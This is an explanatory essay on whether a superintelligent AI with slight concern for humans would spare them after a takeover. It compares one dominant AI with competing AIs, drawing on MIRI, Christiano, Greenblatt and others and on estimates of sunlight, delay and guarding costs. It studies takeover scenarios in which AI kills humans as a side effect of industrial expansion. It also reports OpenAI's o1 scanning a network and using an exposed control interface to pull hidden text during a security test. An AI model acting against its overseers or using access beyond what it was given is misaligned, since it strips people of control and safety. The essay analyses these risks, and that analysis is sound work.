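# Would slight AI concern for humans spare them under one dominant AI but not under competing AIs?

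## The argument that a little concern would be enough

*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems. The leading AI companies say openly that they want to build AI that can do anything a human can, and MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Since about 2022, people who take that prospect seriously have argued over what would happen to humans if such an AI ended up in charge against its makers' wishes. Some think that even slight concern for humans would lead it to leave them alive, because Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach and it would give up almost nothing by sparing them. Others doubt that it would have any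 such concern. The argument might also hold for one AI in full control but fail for many competing AIs.

In this debate, words like "want" and "concern" imply little about an AI's psychology. For MIRI, an AI has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has human-like desires or emotions. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, since it steers towards a win whatever its opponent does. Slight concern likewise means a preference for human survival so weak that the AI would give up only a minute share of its resources for it, such as a billionth. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that more resources help with nearly all goals, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them, even if it has no desire for power itself.

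In an AI takeover, AIs that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over human affairs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, excludes two cases in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The first is AIs controlled by some other group of humans, so a dictator who seized power with obedient AIs would not count. The second is AIs that gain their power through trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

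Most of these writers expect AI-run factories, energy collection and computing to grow very fast after a takeover, first on Earth and in the solar system and then further out. This growth is limited by reachable resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to and use. These resources shrink over time because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which no probe launched from here could ever catch them. An AI that starts later therefore ends up with slightly fewer galaxies, so writers in this debate measure what an AI would lose by sparing humans mostly by how long it would delay the expansion.

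A dominant AI is a single AI, or a bloc acting as one, with no rival able to contest its decisions. Competing AIs are several AIs or AI-run organisations of comparable power that compete for resources under no common authority. Which one arises depends a good deal on how fast AI progresses. If AI that improves AI sets off a rapid feedback loop, the first system to benefit might surpass all others. With slower progress, several systems could reach similar capability at about the same time.

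### Why an indifferent AI would kill

The case for sparing humans is easiest to understand by starting with an AI that has no concern for them at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues only that an AI truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life would destroy them without malice, for three kinds of reasons.

The Sun is the largest source of energy nearby. An AI that wanted its energy might surround it with collectors (a structure known as a Dyson sphere) or take it apart, and Earth would then freeze. The living things on Earth also hold energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is a small one-off gain, but an indifferent AI would have a reason to take it whenever the biosphere yielded more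 energy than it took to harvest, even if the AI also had a star to harvest, because it could take both.

Humans could also build a second superintelligence, which could threaten the first even if the humans themselves did not. Soares thinks removing the humans would be easier than monitoring them all or securing every piece of infrastructure against whatever they built next. Carl Shulman, another long-standing writer on AI risk, disputed in the comments how many resources monitoring would require. He pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what people's bodies consume.

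Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, suggested a more mundane cause of death in a comment on the same post. He wrote that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product, which he finds more plausible and more important than the Dyson sphere. The energy machines use ends up as heat, and enough machines would make the Earth's surface unlivable well before anyone enclosed the Sun. Greenblatt describes the same process when he writes of boiling oceans and a dismantled biosphere.

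Soares expects humans to be able to support themselves by trading with the AI only until it can rearrange the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars could do their work. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

Christiano and Greenblatt do not dispute the core of this. Greenblatt says that if AIs held effectively all power, had no motive of their own to keep humans alive and had no outside incentive to do so, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. By an outside incentive he means that some other party, such as an alien civilisation the AI might meet later, would reward it for sparing humans. Christiano treats death from sheer indifference as possible, though less likely than several other ways AI could kill everyone, and Soares took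 him to have accepted the conditional claim. Many of the gains on Soares's list are tiny, but even a tiny gain would be enough for an AI with no concern for humans, because it would have no reason to forgo it.

### The argument in four premises

Slight concern for humans may be enough to outweigh an AI's reasons not to spare them. The argument has the following steps, most of which come from Christiano's comment.

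1. Keeping humans alive costs an AI only a minute share of its reachable resources.
2. The AI has at least slight concern for human survival.
3. An agent with slight concern pays any cost that is smaller than that concern.
4. Nothing else leads the AI to kill humans.

Therefore, humans survive.

The first three premises amount to a comparison between two very small numbers. Let *c* be the share of its final resources that the AI would lose by sparing humans, and let *k* be the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. Humans survive if *k* is greater than *c*, so it is not enough for *k* to be above zero. For example, an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources would not spare humans if doing so took a billionth.

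Premise 1 is a claim about physics and timing, and the main disputants disagree about it less than about anything else. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts that Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI has no reason to do something just because it would take few resources, as a billionaire does not hand over $77 just because he would not miss it. This is not an objection to the four premises taken together, because premise 2 supplies the reason he says is missing.

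Premise 2 is the most disputed. Yudkowsky conceded on the Bankless podcast (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, 2023) that an AI that cared even slightly about humans would leave them alive. But he said that producing a little care is the same engineering problem as producing complete care, and that nobody knows how to solve it. Christiano replies that there are many ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, including ways no engineer planned.

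Premise 3 could fail even if slight concern is defined as a willingness to give up a small share, because a real system could have that preference and not act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very low priorities, even those that need very few resources, because attending to each one is more trouble than it is worth. He thinks that AIs in the middle of a vast industrial project might be better placed to do so. An impatient AI is a harder case, because if it counts a month's delay now as a serious loss, then *c* is large by its own reckoning, however few galaxies it would lose by waiting.

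Premise 4 covers the reasons an AI might kill people even if sparing them would take few resources. An AI that is still fighting for control might kill people to help it win, or to carry out a threat meant to make governments back down. It might want to use Earth for something else, such as a giant data centre, or it might simply dislike humans. Greenblatt himself says that slight concern would do little against motives this strong. The argument therefore applies best to the period after an AI has secured its power, when humans are merely in the way. That restriction is a large part of why he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with roughly a one in four chance of killing everyone, even though he thinks keeping humans alive would take so few resources.

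### What it means to be spared

"Survive" in the conclusion means only that people remain alive, even if they have lost all control of the future. A slightly concerned AI might leave the planet habitable, or it might let the oceans boil and keep the population in a shelter, which would take fewer resources. Greenblatt even counts people as alive if the AI scans their brains and runs them as software, provided that they consent or would not object on reflection. If they would object, he counts this as death, as he does any forced alteration that leaves someone an utterly different person. By Soares's similar standard, an AI that cared about something resembling humans and replaced them with an improved imitation would have killed them.

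Writers disagree about how much this kind of survival matters. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life. Soares had said in 2023 that he gave little thought to whether humans might keep some small refuge, since losing everything else mattered so much more. Shulman replied in the comments that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. He added that telling them death is nearly certain, if it isn't, would mislead them about what they care about most, and compared this to a climate campaigner claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

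### One AI or many

Soares's post refers to "the AI" throughout, and this section has so far done the same. One commenter objected that this assumes a single system in charge of the world. Another asked what difference it made, since several AIs could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. A third drew a parallel with the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and subjugated the local people anyway. For humans, then, many AIs may be much like one, since humans have lost power in either case. The relevant comparison is among the AIs themselves, and it depends on whether any of them can be generous without falling behind the others.

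The comparative claim is that a dominant AI with slight concern would spare humans, but competing AIs with the same initial concern would not unless they could reach and keep an agreement. Competition could make premise 1 false by raising *c*. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but Christiano points out that an AI in a contest may lose a much larger share of the total to a competitor that does not wait. He considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt also lists an industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate as a condition under which slight concern would not be enough.

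Competition could also break premise 2 by driving *k* towards zero. Raymond Arnold (Raemon) argues this in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). He assumes an unusually gentle start, in which the early AIs are fairly kind and Earth is a protected zone. But digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and the lineages that grab the most resources leave the most descendants. After enough generations, the AIs that hold most of the resources may no longer share the early AIs' concern for humans. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would be gone within 10 to 80 years, though he thinks 80 is very unrealistic.

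The AIs could avoid both problems by reaching an agreement. If every AI accepts the same delay, none loses ground to the others, and *c* falls to about what it would be for a dominant AI. If they also agree early enough to restrain the most acquisitive lineages, the concern that some of them started with can last. Arnold thinks superintelligences could probably make such an agreement but worries that they would make it too late.

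Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt think AIs are likely enough to have slight concern for humans that nobody should call extinction the near-certain result of a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a tiny amount of the right kind of concern would be enough, but expect AIs to lack it. Arnold accepts that AIs could have this concern, but expects competition to destroy it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the number of AIs hardly matters, because humans would die either way. Soares also expects less competition. In his reply to Christiano, he traced their disagreement about drawn-out fights for resources to their different views of how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

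## What it would cost to keep humans alive

To spare humans, an AI with no rivals would mainly have to leave them some sunlight and expand a little more slowly than it otherwise could. Nobody knows how such an AI would build its industry, but we can roughly estimate both losses from basic physics.

### Sunlight

Earth catches sunlight like a flat disc of its own radius, *R*, which has an area of π*R*². By the time the light has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share of the Sun's light is therefore

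π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

*R* is about 6.4 million metres and *d* is about 150 billion metres, so the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses the same figure, and his $77 is that share of a billionaire's fortune.

People could live on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky points out, so 8 billion bodies use 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but even if feeding and housing people took a thousand times the energy their bodies use, the total would be 2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output.

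These are shares of a single star. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that the region we could still affect holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. By his figures, they give off about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun. For an AI that could reach most of them, all the sunlight that falls on Earth would be about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of its eventual power supply.

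### A gap in the swarm

An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy would probably build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors in orbit, rather than a solid shell. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how machines could build a swarm by taking Mercury apart. Half of Mercury's mass would become thin mirrors at about the planet's current distance from the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and each batch of collectors would power the mining for later ones. If it took five years to turn a load of rock into working collectors, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

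Earth orbits outside this swarm, so it would lose sunlight as the collectors filled in. On that schedule, it would lose almost none for about 27 years, a few percent in the following year, and nearly all the rest by the end. The collectors would re-emit much of the energy as infrared, some of which would warm Earth, but plants cannot grow on infrared. Yudkowsky therefore asks what it would take to let some sunlight through the swarm.

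Treating the Sun as a point gives a quick estimate of the gap's size. The collectors between the Sun and Earth at any moment would then cover 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, a patch about 5,000 kilometres across. As Earth went round the Sun, this patch would sweep out a ring covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. The AI could leave the whole ring empty or give the collectors engines so they could move out of Earth's sunlight.

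But the Sun is much too wide for this to work. Mercury is about 5,000 kilometres across and looks like a small black dot from Earth when it passes in front of the Sun, so a gap of that size in a complete swarm would look like a small bright dot in a dark sky. For Earth to get full sunlight, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area. Leaving an empty ring along the plane of Earth's orbit would not work either, because every orbit round the Sun crosses that plane. The collectors would have to move aside or turn edge-on whenever they came between Earth and the Sun. The AI would also have to keep clearing away broken ones, or the gap would slowly close.

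Only about one part in 30,000 of the light through this gap would hit Earth. If other collectors farther out caught the rest, the AI would lose little more than the original 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they caught none of it, the AI would lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, far more than a billionth. That could matter to an AI that wanted nothing beyond the solar system.

The gap would hardly matter to an AI heading for other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the swarm's output could launch fusion-powered probes at 80 percent of the speed of light towards every galaxy within their range. The gap would add about a third of a second. The six-hour figure assumes that each probe carries a self-copying machine of only 30 grams. With the heaviest machine they consider, 500 tonnes, the launch would take 11,400 years and the gap would add about eight weeks.

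### Delay

Christiano and Greenblatt think that AIs would mainly lose time by sparing humans, because Earth can shed the heat from machines only by getting warmer. Extra heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, and 10 percent would warm it by about 7 degrees, leaving aside feedbacks such as melting ice. Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. An industry on Earth that used about 700 times as much, from fusion or from power beamed down from space, would cause the 7 degrees of warming. Energy use would have to double between nine and ten times to reach that level.

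An AI that ignored people could keep growing on Earth well past that point. One that wanted them to live would have to move its growth into space sooner, or build shelters first. Either choice would delay its growth, and the length of the delay would depend on how fast its industry doubled. If the AI ended up with a quarter of the industry it would otherwise have had, it would be two doublings behind. With each doubling taking two weeks, it would reach every later stage about a month late.

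Doublings that fast are at least conceivable. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks and that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. But according to the same article, almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for advanced AI to build things like Dyson swarms, and Binder's is the only public attempt of this kind its authors could think of.

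Estimates of how much keeping Earth livable would delay an AI are informed guesses. Christiano guessed "more like a month than a year", and said the answer depended heavily on how the takeoff went. He thought MIRI's picture of very rapid progress, which he finds implausible, would imply hours or days. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

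Ord's work makes it possible to turn these delays into lost resources. Light that left Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured against the galaxies, that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

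3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A delay of one month would therefore cost

1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one part in 60 billion. In absolute terms this is a quarter of a galaxy, with billions of stars in it.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
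| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 31 years | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million years | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Greenblatt's claim that an AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources by the delay therefore holds up. It would lose a sixtieth of a billionth by waiting a month and a fifth of a billionth by waiting a year. Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. It would lose a billionth by waiting five years and a trillionth by waiting about two days.

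But the result depends on how fast industry grows. If each doubling took a year, an AI delayed by two doublings would still lose less than half a billionth of its potential resources. If sparing people delayed it by a single round of the five-year process in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, it would lose a full billionth. An AI willing to give up a billionth could just about accept that delay, but one willing to give up only a trillionth could not accept even a month.

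Ord finds that these shares are much the same for any probe speed between 2 percent and 100 percent of the speed of light, because slower probes can reach fewer galaxies in the first place. His figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it does not, galaxies may not pass out of reach for good, and delay would probably mean losing fewer of them.

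Ord sees little reason to hurry. He points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by as much. A patient AI might therefore spend years on better probes anyway. Sparing humans would then add to the delay only if the restrictions on Earth slowed that work. A month's delay would matter much more to an AI that was impatient or racing others.

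An AI that never left the solar system would lose more sunlight by leaving Earth lit than by delaying collection for a month. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years, so a month's delay would again lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the sunlight that remains. Leaving Earth in sunlight for all that time would mean giving up at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than 25 times as much.

### An intact Earth, shelters or emulations

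How much an AI would have to give up also depends on what it wanted to save. Greenblatt thinks it would have to give up the most to keep Earth intact, less to keep people alive on a ruined Earth, and the least to preserve people only as brain emulations (software copies of scanned brains).

To keep Earth intact, the AI would have to move heavy industry off the planet before the heat built up, leave the ground and oceans alone, and maintain the gap in its swarm. Greenblatt thinks this would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The planet's matter hardly affects the total, since Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass.

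The Sun's mass could be a bigger problem. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would want the Sun more for its matter than for its light, because the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy in the computer's mass. All the light the Sun will still emit amounts to about 0.03 percent of the energy in the Sun's mass. The essay predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. This would happen even under a single coordinated regime, although such a regime might be more careful about steps that are hard to reverse.

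In the long run, leaving the Sun alone would mean giving up one star out of at least 10²¹. The loss could be larger early on, when the AI had no other star. The nearest is 4.25 light-years away, which is eight and a half years' travel at half the speed of light. If the AI could not start its wider expansion until it had a star to dismantle, that delay would lose it almost two billionths of those stars. But it might not need to dismantle a star so early. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the launches run on the Sun's light and use matter from Mercury. The AI could also take the Sun apart and light Earth artificially.

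If humans lived in shelters, the AI would not have to keep Earth's climate habitable, but it would have to build the shelters. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that in an economy that was dismantling Earth, oxygen, food and a safe environment would no longer be free. They would be complex, expensive products, and an AI that valued someone's survival at only a dollar would not buy them.

The commenter has a fair point about timing, because the AI would need the shelters while its industry was still fairly small. If, for illustration, a sealed habitat took 1,000 tonnes of material per person, sheltering everyone would take 8 trillion tonnes. Humanity now extracts about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, so this would take 80 years at today's rate. If the AI's use of materials grew in step with its energy use, the shelters would take about six weeks of its output by the time its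 industry had warmed Earth by 7 degrees. By this rough estimate, building them would take roughly the month that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind. The commenter's objection would then hold for an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources, but not for one willing to give up a billionth.

Brain emulations would take up very little space. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in one human brain. At the densest storage they consider, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, emulations of everyone alive would fit into about 130 grams. At the density of DNA, they would take about 7 kilograms. Running them would need energy, but the AI could wait to run them until it had plenty.

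Scanning everyone before the environment collapsed would therefore account for most of the resources the AI gave up. Greenblatt suggests that keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or possibly less. That is equivalent to a delay of about two days, which would be very little time to scan 8 billion brains unless the AI had prepared the equipment beforehand.

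The strength of an AI's concern could therefore determine what kind of survival people got. An AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth of its resources could wait about 18 days. That might be too short to save Earth or build shelters, but long enough to scan people. Many of them would consider being scanned a form of death.

### Guarding people for ever

Besides giving up any sunlight and accepting any delay, the AI would have to keep people from building a rival superintelligence. Soares expects them to keep looking for ways around any system meant to stop them.

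The superintelligent guards that Shulman proposed, several for each person, could also run the habitat and control the technology in it. They would be copies of the secure systems the AI used everywhere else, so the AI would not have to invent anything new. He thought they would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Shulman also expected the guards to use little energy compared with people's bodies, but a leading AI chip now draws about 700 watts, seven times as much as a person. His conclusion would still hold with such chips. Ten for each of 8 billion people would draw 5.6 × 10¹³ watts, about three times as much power as humanity uses today and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. The AI would have to supply this power for as long as there were people to guard, but the guards would use a shrinking share of its total energy as it spread to other stars.

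The risk that the guards fail is more serious. If a rival built by humans could take everything from the AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of that would reduce the AI's expected resources by a billionth, about 60 times the loss from a month's delay. For an AI with only slight concern for humans, keeping them alive would be worth the risk only if the guards made that chance far smaller.

Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources and much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. He gave no calculation, but a dominant AI would control the factories and chips that people would need to build a rival system. The danger would also shrink over time, because a rival built later on Earth could catch few of the probes that the dominant AI had already sent to other galaxies at close to the speed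 of light. An AI still fighting for control would have neither advantage.

### Making every later computation harder

Another objection, from a commenter in a later online debate, is that taking humans into account would require a lot of computing. An AI that cared about humans would have to include them in its plans indefinitely, and the better humanity did, the more the AI would have to model. The commenter compared this to adding a second arm to a pendulum or another player to a game, which can make a simple problem very hard. The AI would lose many of the shortcuts that make calculations manageable, such as setting a quantity to zero or relying on a symmetry. Even deciding how much sunlight to leave might use more computing than the sunlight was worth.

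That last claim is hard to believe, since the sunlight falling on Earth carries nearly 10,000 times as much power as humanity uses. The more general worry depends on how many of the AI's calculations would involve humans. If there are 10²¹ stars within reach, a billionth of the AI's eventual computing would use the power of a trillion stars, several times as many as there are in the Milky Way. Looking after one planet should take far less. A probe building machines in a distant galaxy could leave humans out of its calculations. Nearer Earth, the AI could set aside a fixed region for people, leave the details to the guards, and everywhere else treat the region as a place to avoid.

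The objection is stronger at the beginning, when all the AI's industry is close to Earth and many of its decisions could affect the people there. But even if concern for humans slowed everything the AI did by 1 percent for ten years, the total delay would be only about five weeks. By Ord's figures, that would reduce the number of galaxies it could reach by a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

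## The reply that a billionaire will not give you $77

Some people think superintelligence would be safe because the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's tiny share of the resources and would leave the planet alone. This view was common among effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In the post that Yudkowsky set out to answer in September 2024, the writer also denied that anyone could make an AI care about humans, and so was relying on the size of the Solar System alone.

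Yudkowsky's reply was about Bernard Arnault, the head of the French luxury group LVMH, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is

$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ = $77.18.

Asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth is therefore like asking Arnault for $77.18, which he could easily afford but would not give you.

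An AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, and it would get nothing in return unless it was fond of something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that random generosity would be unlikely to help either. If Arnault gave $77 to one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that.

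In a follow-up, Yudkowsky said he meant only that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it does not have. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Yudkowsky said he did not mean that Arnault had never done any good.

For an AI that could reach other galaxies, $77 overstates the equivalent loss. A month's delay would lose it one part in 60 billion of its resources, equivalent to about $3 for Arnault, and a year's delay would be equivalent to $34. But Arnault would not send a stranger even $3 just because he could afford it.

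### Would an AI want all the sunlight?

The analogy assumes that the AI has a use for the extra energy. An AI that had no use for more than a few gigawatts would have no reason to enclose the Sun and would hardly affect Earth's climate.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would stop at such a system. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can solve hard problems, and he thinks training an AI on harder problems also makes it more tenacious.

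His example was OpenAI's o1, then its latest model. In one security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start because of a bug in the test system. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had left a control interface exposed. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the hidden text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

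Yudkowsky's other reasons are more theoretical. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. And if training gave an AI a hundred unplanned preferences, at least one of them could probably always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy. That preference alone would make the AI want the whole output of the Sun.

A commenter countered with the example of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and once a win is certain it makes no effort to finish quickly. They tried penalising long games, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse. An AI with a goal like that might stop expanding once it had secured what it wanted. But HexHex gives nothing up for its opponent's sake, and an AI that needed a lot of industry to secure its goal could make Earth unlivable before it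 stopped.

### Could humans pay for the sunlight?

Perhaps humans could offer an AI something in exchange. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if you have a cookie and Arnault would get more than $77 of value from it, he will pay that much only if he can't get one for less elsewhere.

People who expect trade to protect humans often appeal to comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. This principle holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

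| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To supply itself with 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To supply itself with 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it needs for a hot dog. Both countries therefore gain if they trade buns for hot dogs at a rate between those two. In the example, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

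None of this implies that Sylvanians earn enough to live on. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that the workers on both sides survive. As Yudkowsky points out, the law does not guarantee that horses will be kept from the glue factory once there are cars, because a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. It also does not imply that Europeans stood to gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

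He thinks it would be odd if humans could produce more with Earth's sunlight, by a superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could. A rough calculation suggests he is right. Even if crops turned 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding one 100-watt human body would take 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would turn that into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run at least one of today's leading AI chips. An AI would therefore lose by feeding a worker who produced less than that chip could.

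*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky from the same month, argues instead that Ricardo's model makes each country better off than if left alone only when each is free to refuse the trade, a choice horses never had. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he would still have reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese would benefit only if he wanted them to. By this reasoning, humans would not be safe even if they did make better use of the sunlight, because a superintelligence could force them to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that an AI would trade with people who already had protective guarantees, but that trade would not make people without them any safer.

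Economists who are less worried about AI usually assume that these guarantees will last. One author, writing for the economics site Econlib in May 2026, accepted that comparative advantage does not determine how the gains are divided, and cited a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. But the author expects computing to remain scarce, partly because transistors can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the width of an atom. Yet the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and smaller transistors can explain little of that drop. Scarcity could also hurt people, because AIs short of energy would bid against them for the land and sunlight needed to grow food.

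A more serious objection is that fighting usually uses more resources than trading. One commenter pointed out that some countries have almost no armed forces, yet their neighbours do not invade. AIs will also start out within a system of law and property and, unlike horses, can make contracts. Yudkowsky's own number can support this objection, because if Earth's sunlight is worth only half a billionth of an AI's income, even a small risk of resistance could make the sunlight not worth taking.

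That is a good reason for an AI to cooperate while humans can still resist, but it does not help much after a takeover. An AI in full control would not have to attack anyone, because the heat from its industry would kill people. Another commenter described how even a peaceful transition could go wrong. If AIs produced everything while humans lived on dividends and taxes, the AIs would only have to agree among themselves to stop paying.

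### What would Arnault really do?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers accepted his conclusion about an indifferent AI but thought he had picked a bad example, because Arnault does give money away. One commenter put his donations at about $100 million, which is roughly 0.06 percent of $170 billion and 1.3 million times $77.18. Another wrote that anyone who expected such a rich man to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. This commenter agreed that Arnault's giving implies nothing about superintelligences, but thought the example failed to illustrate Yudkowsky's point.

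Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that billionaires give to charity. According to one reader, an earlier version on Twitter used Bill Gates and said that he gives to charity for his own purposes but would still not give you the money. Yudkowsky then switched to Arnault because he was frustrated that people fixated on Gates's giving. Arnault's gifts fit the same pattern, since he has supported causes such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. His record suggests that a rich agent with many interests can easily spend a million times more on the minor ones than Earth's sunlight would require. It doesn't settle whether humans would be among an AI's minor interests.

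Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have. One commenter suggested a different story, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year. Arnault took it over against your will and built it into one that makes $170 billion a year. You now ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve, and the real Arnault would probably agree.

But he would agree because he has ordinary human feelings about fairness and gratitude, and the commenter accepted that a superintelligence might not. For an AI without those feelings, the sunlight that reaches Earth is no different from the rest. Arnault, however, can throw away a stranger's letter without thinking about it, whereas an AI about to industrialise the Solar System will know that people are in the way. It is therefore less likely to let them die through neglect.

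Another difference is the number of people asking. Giving $77.18 to each of 8 billion people would take about $617 billion, more than three and a half times Arnault's fortune, so he has to turn almost everyone down, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. The commenter who raised this objection thought that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

Someone else argued, in the voice of a far-future AI called GPT-100, that humans seem an obvious choice for an AI's charity only to other humans. GPT-100 said that if it gave humans an Earth, the GPT-99s would want one too, and so would every earlier model. It was more impressed by the hominids who invented fire and language than by the humans who built the first AIs. It added that humans had done little to save Neanderthals or the millions of other species they wiped out, and had mostly set aside cheap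 land for parks. It would rather spend the energy on GPT-89s in need.

If the AI had only the Sun, the number of claimants could matter a lot. A billionth of the Sun's power would supply two Earths with sunlight, but not three. If the AI could reach most of the galaxies that Ord counts, a billionth of its power would equal the sunlight falling on about 2 × 10²⁰ Earths. Older AI models are software, so the AI could also store them and run them later. Humans would be unusual in needing the AI to slow down at the start.

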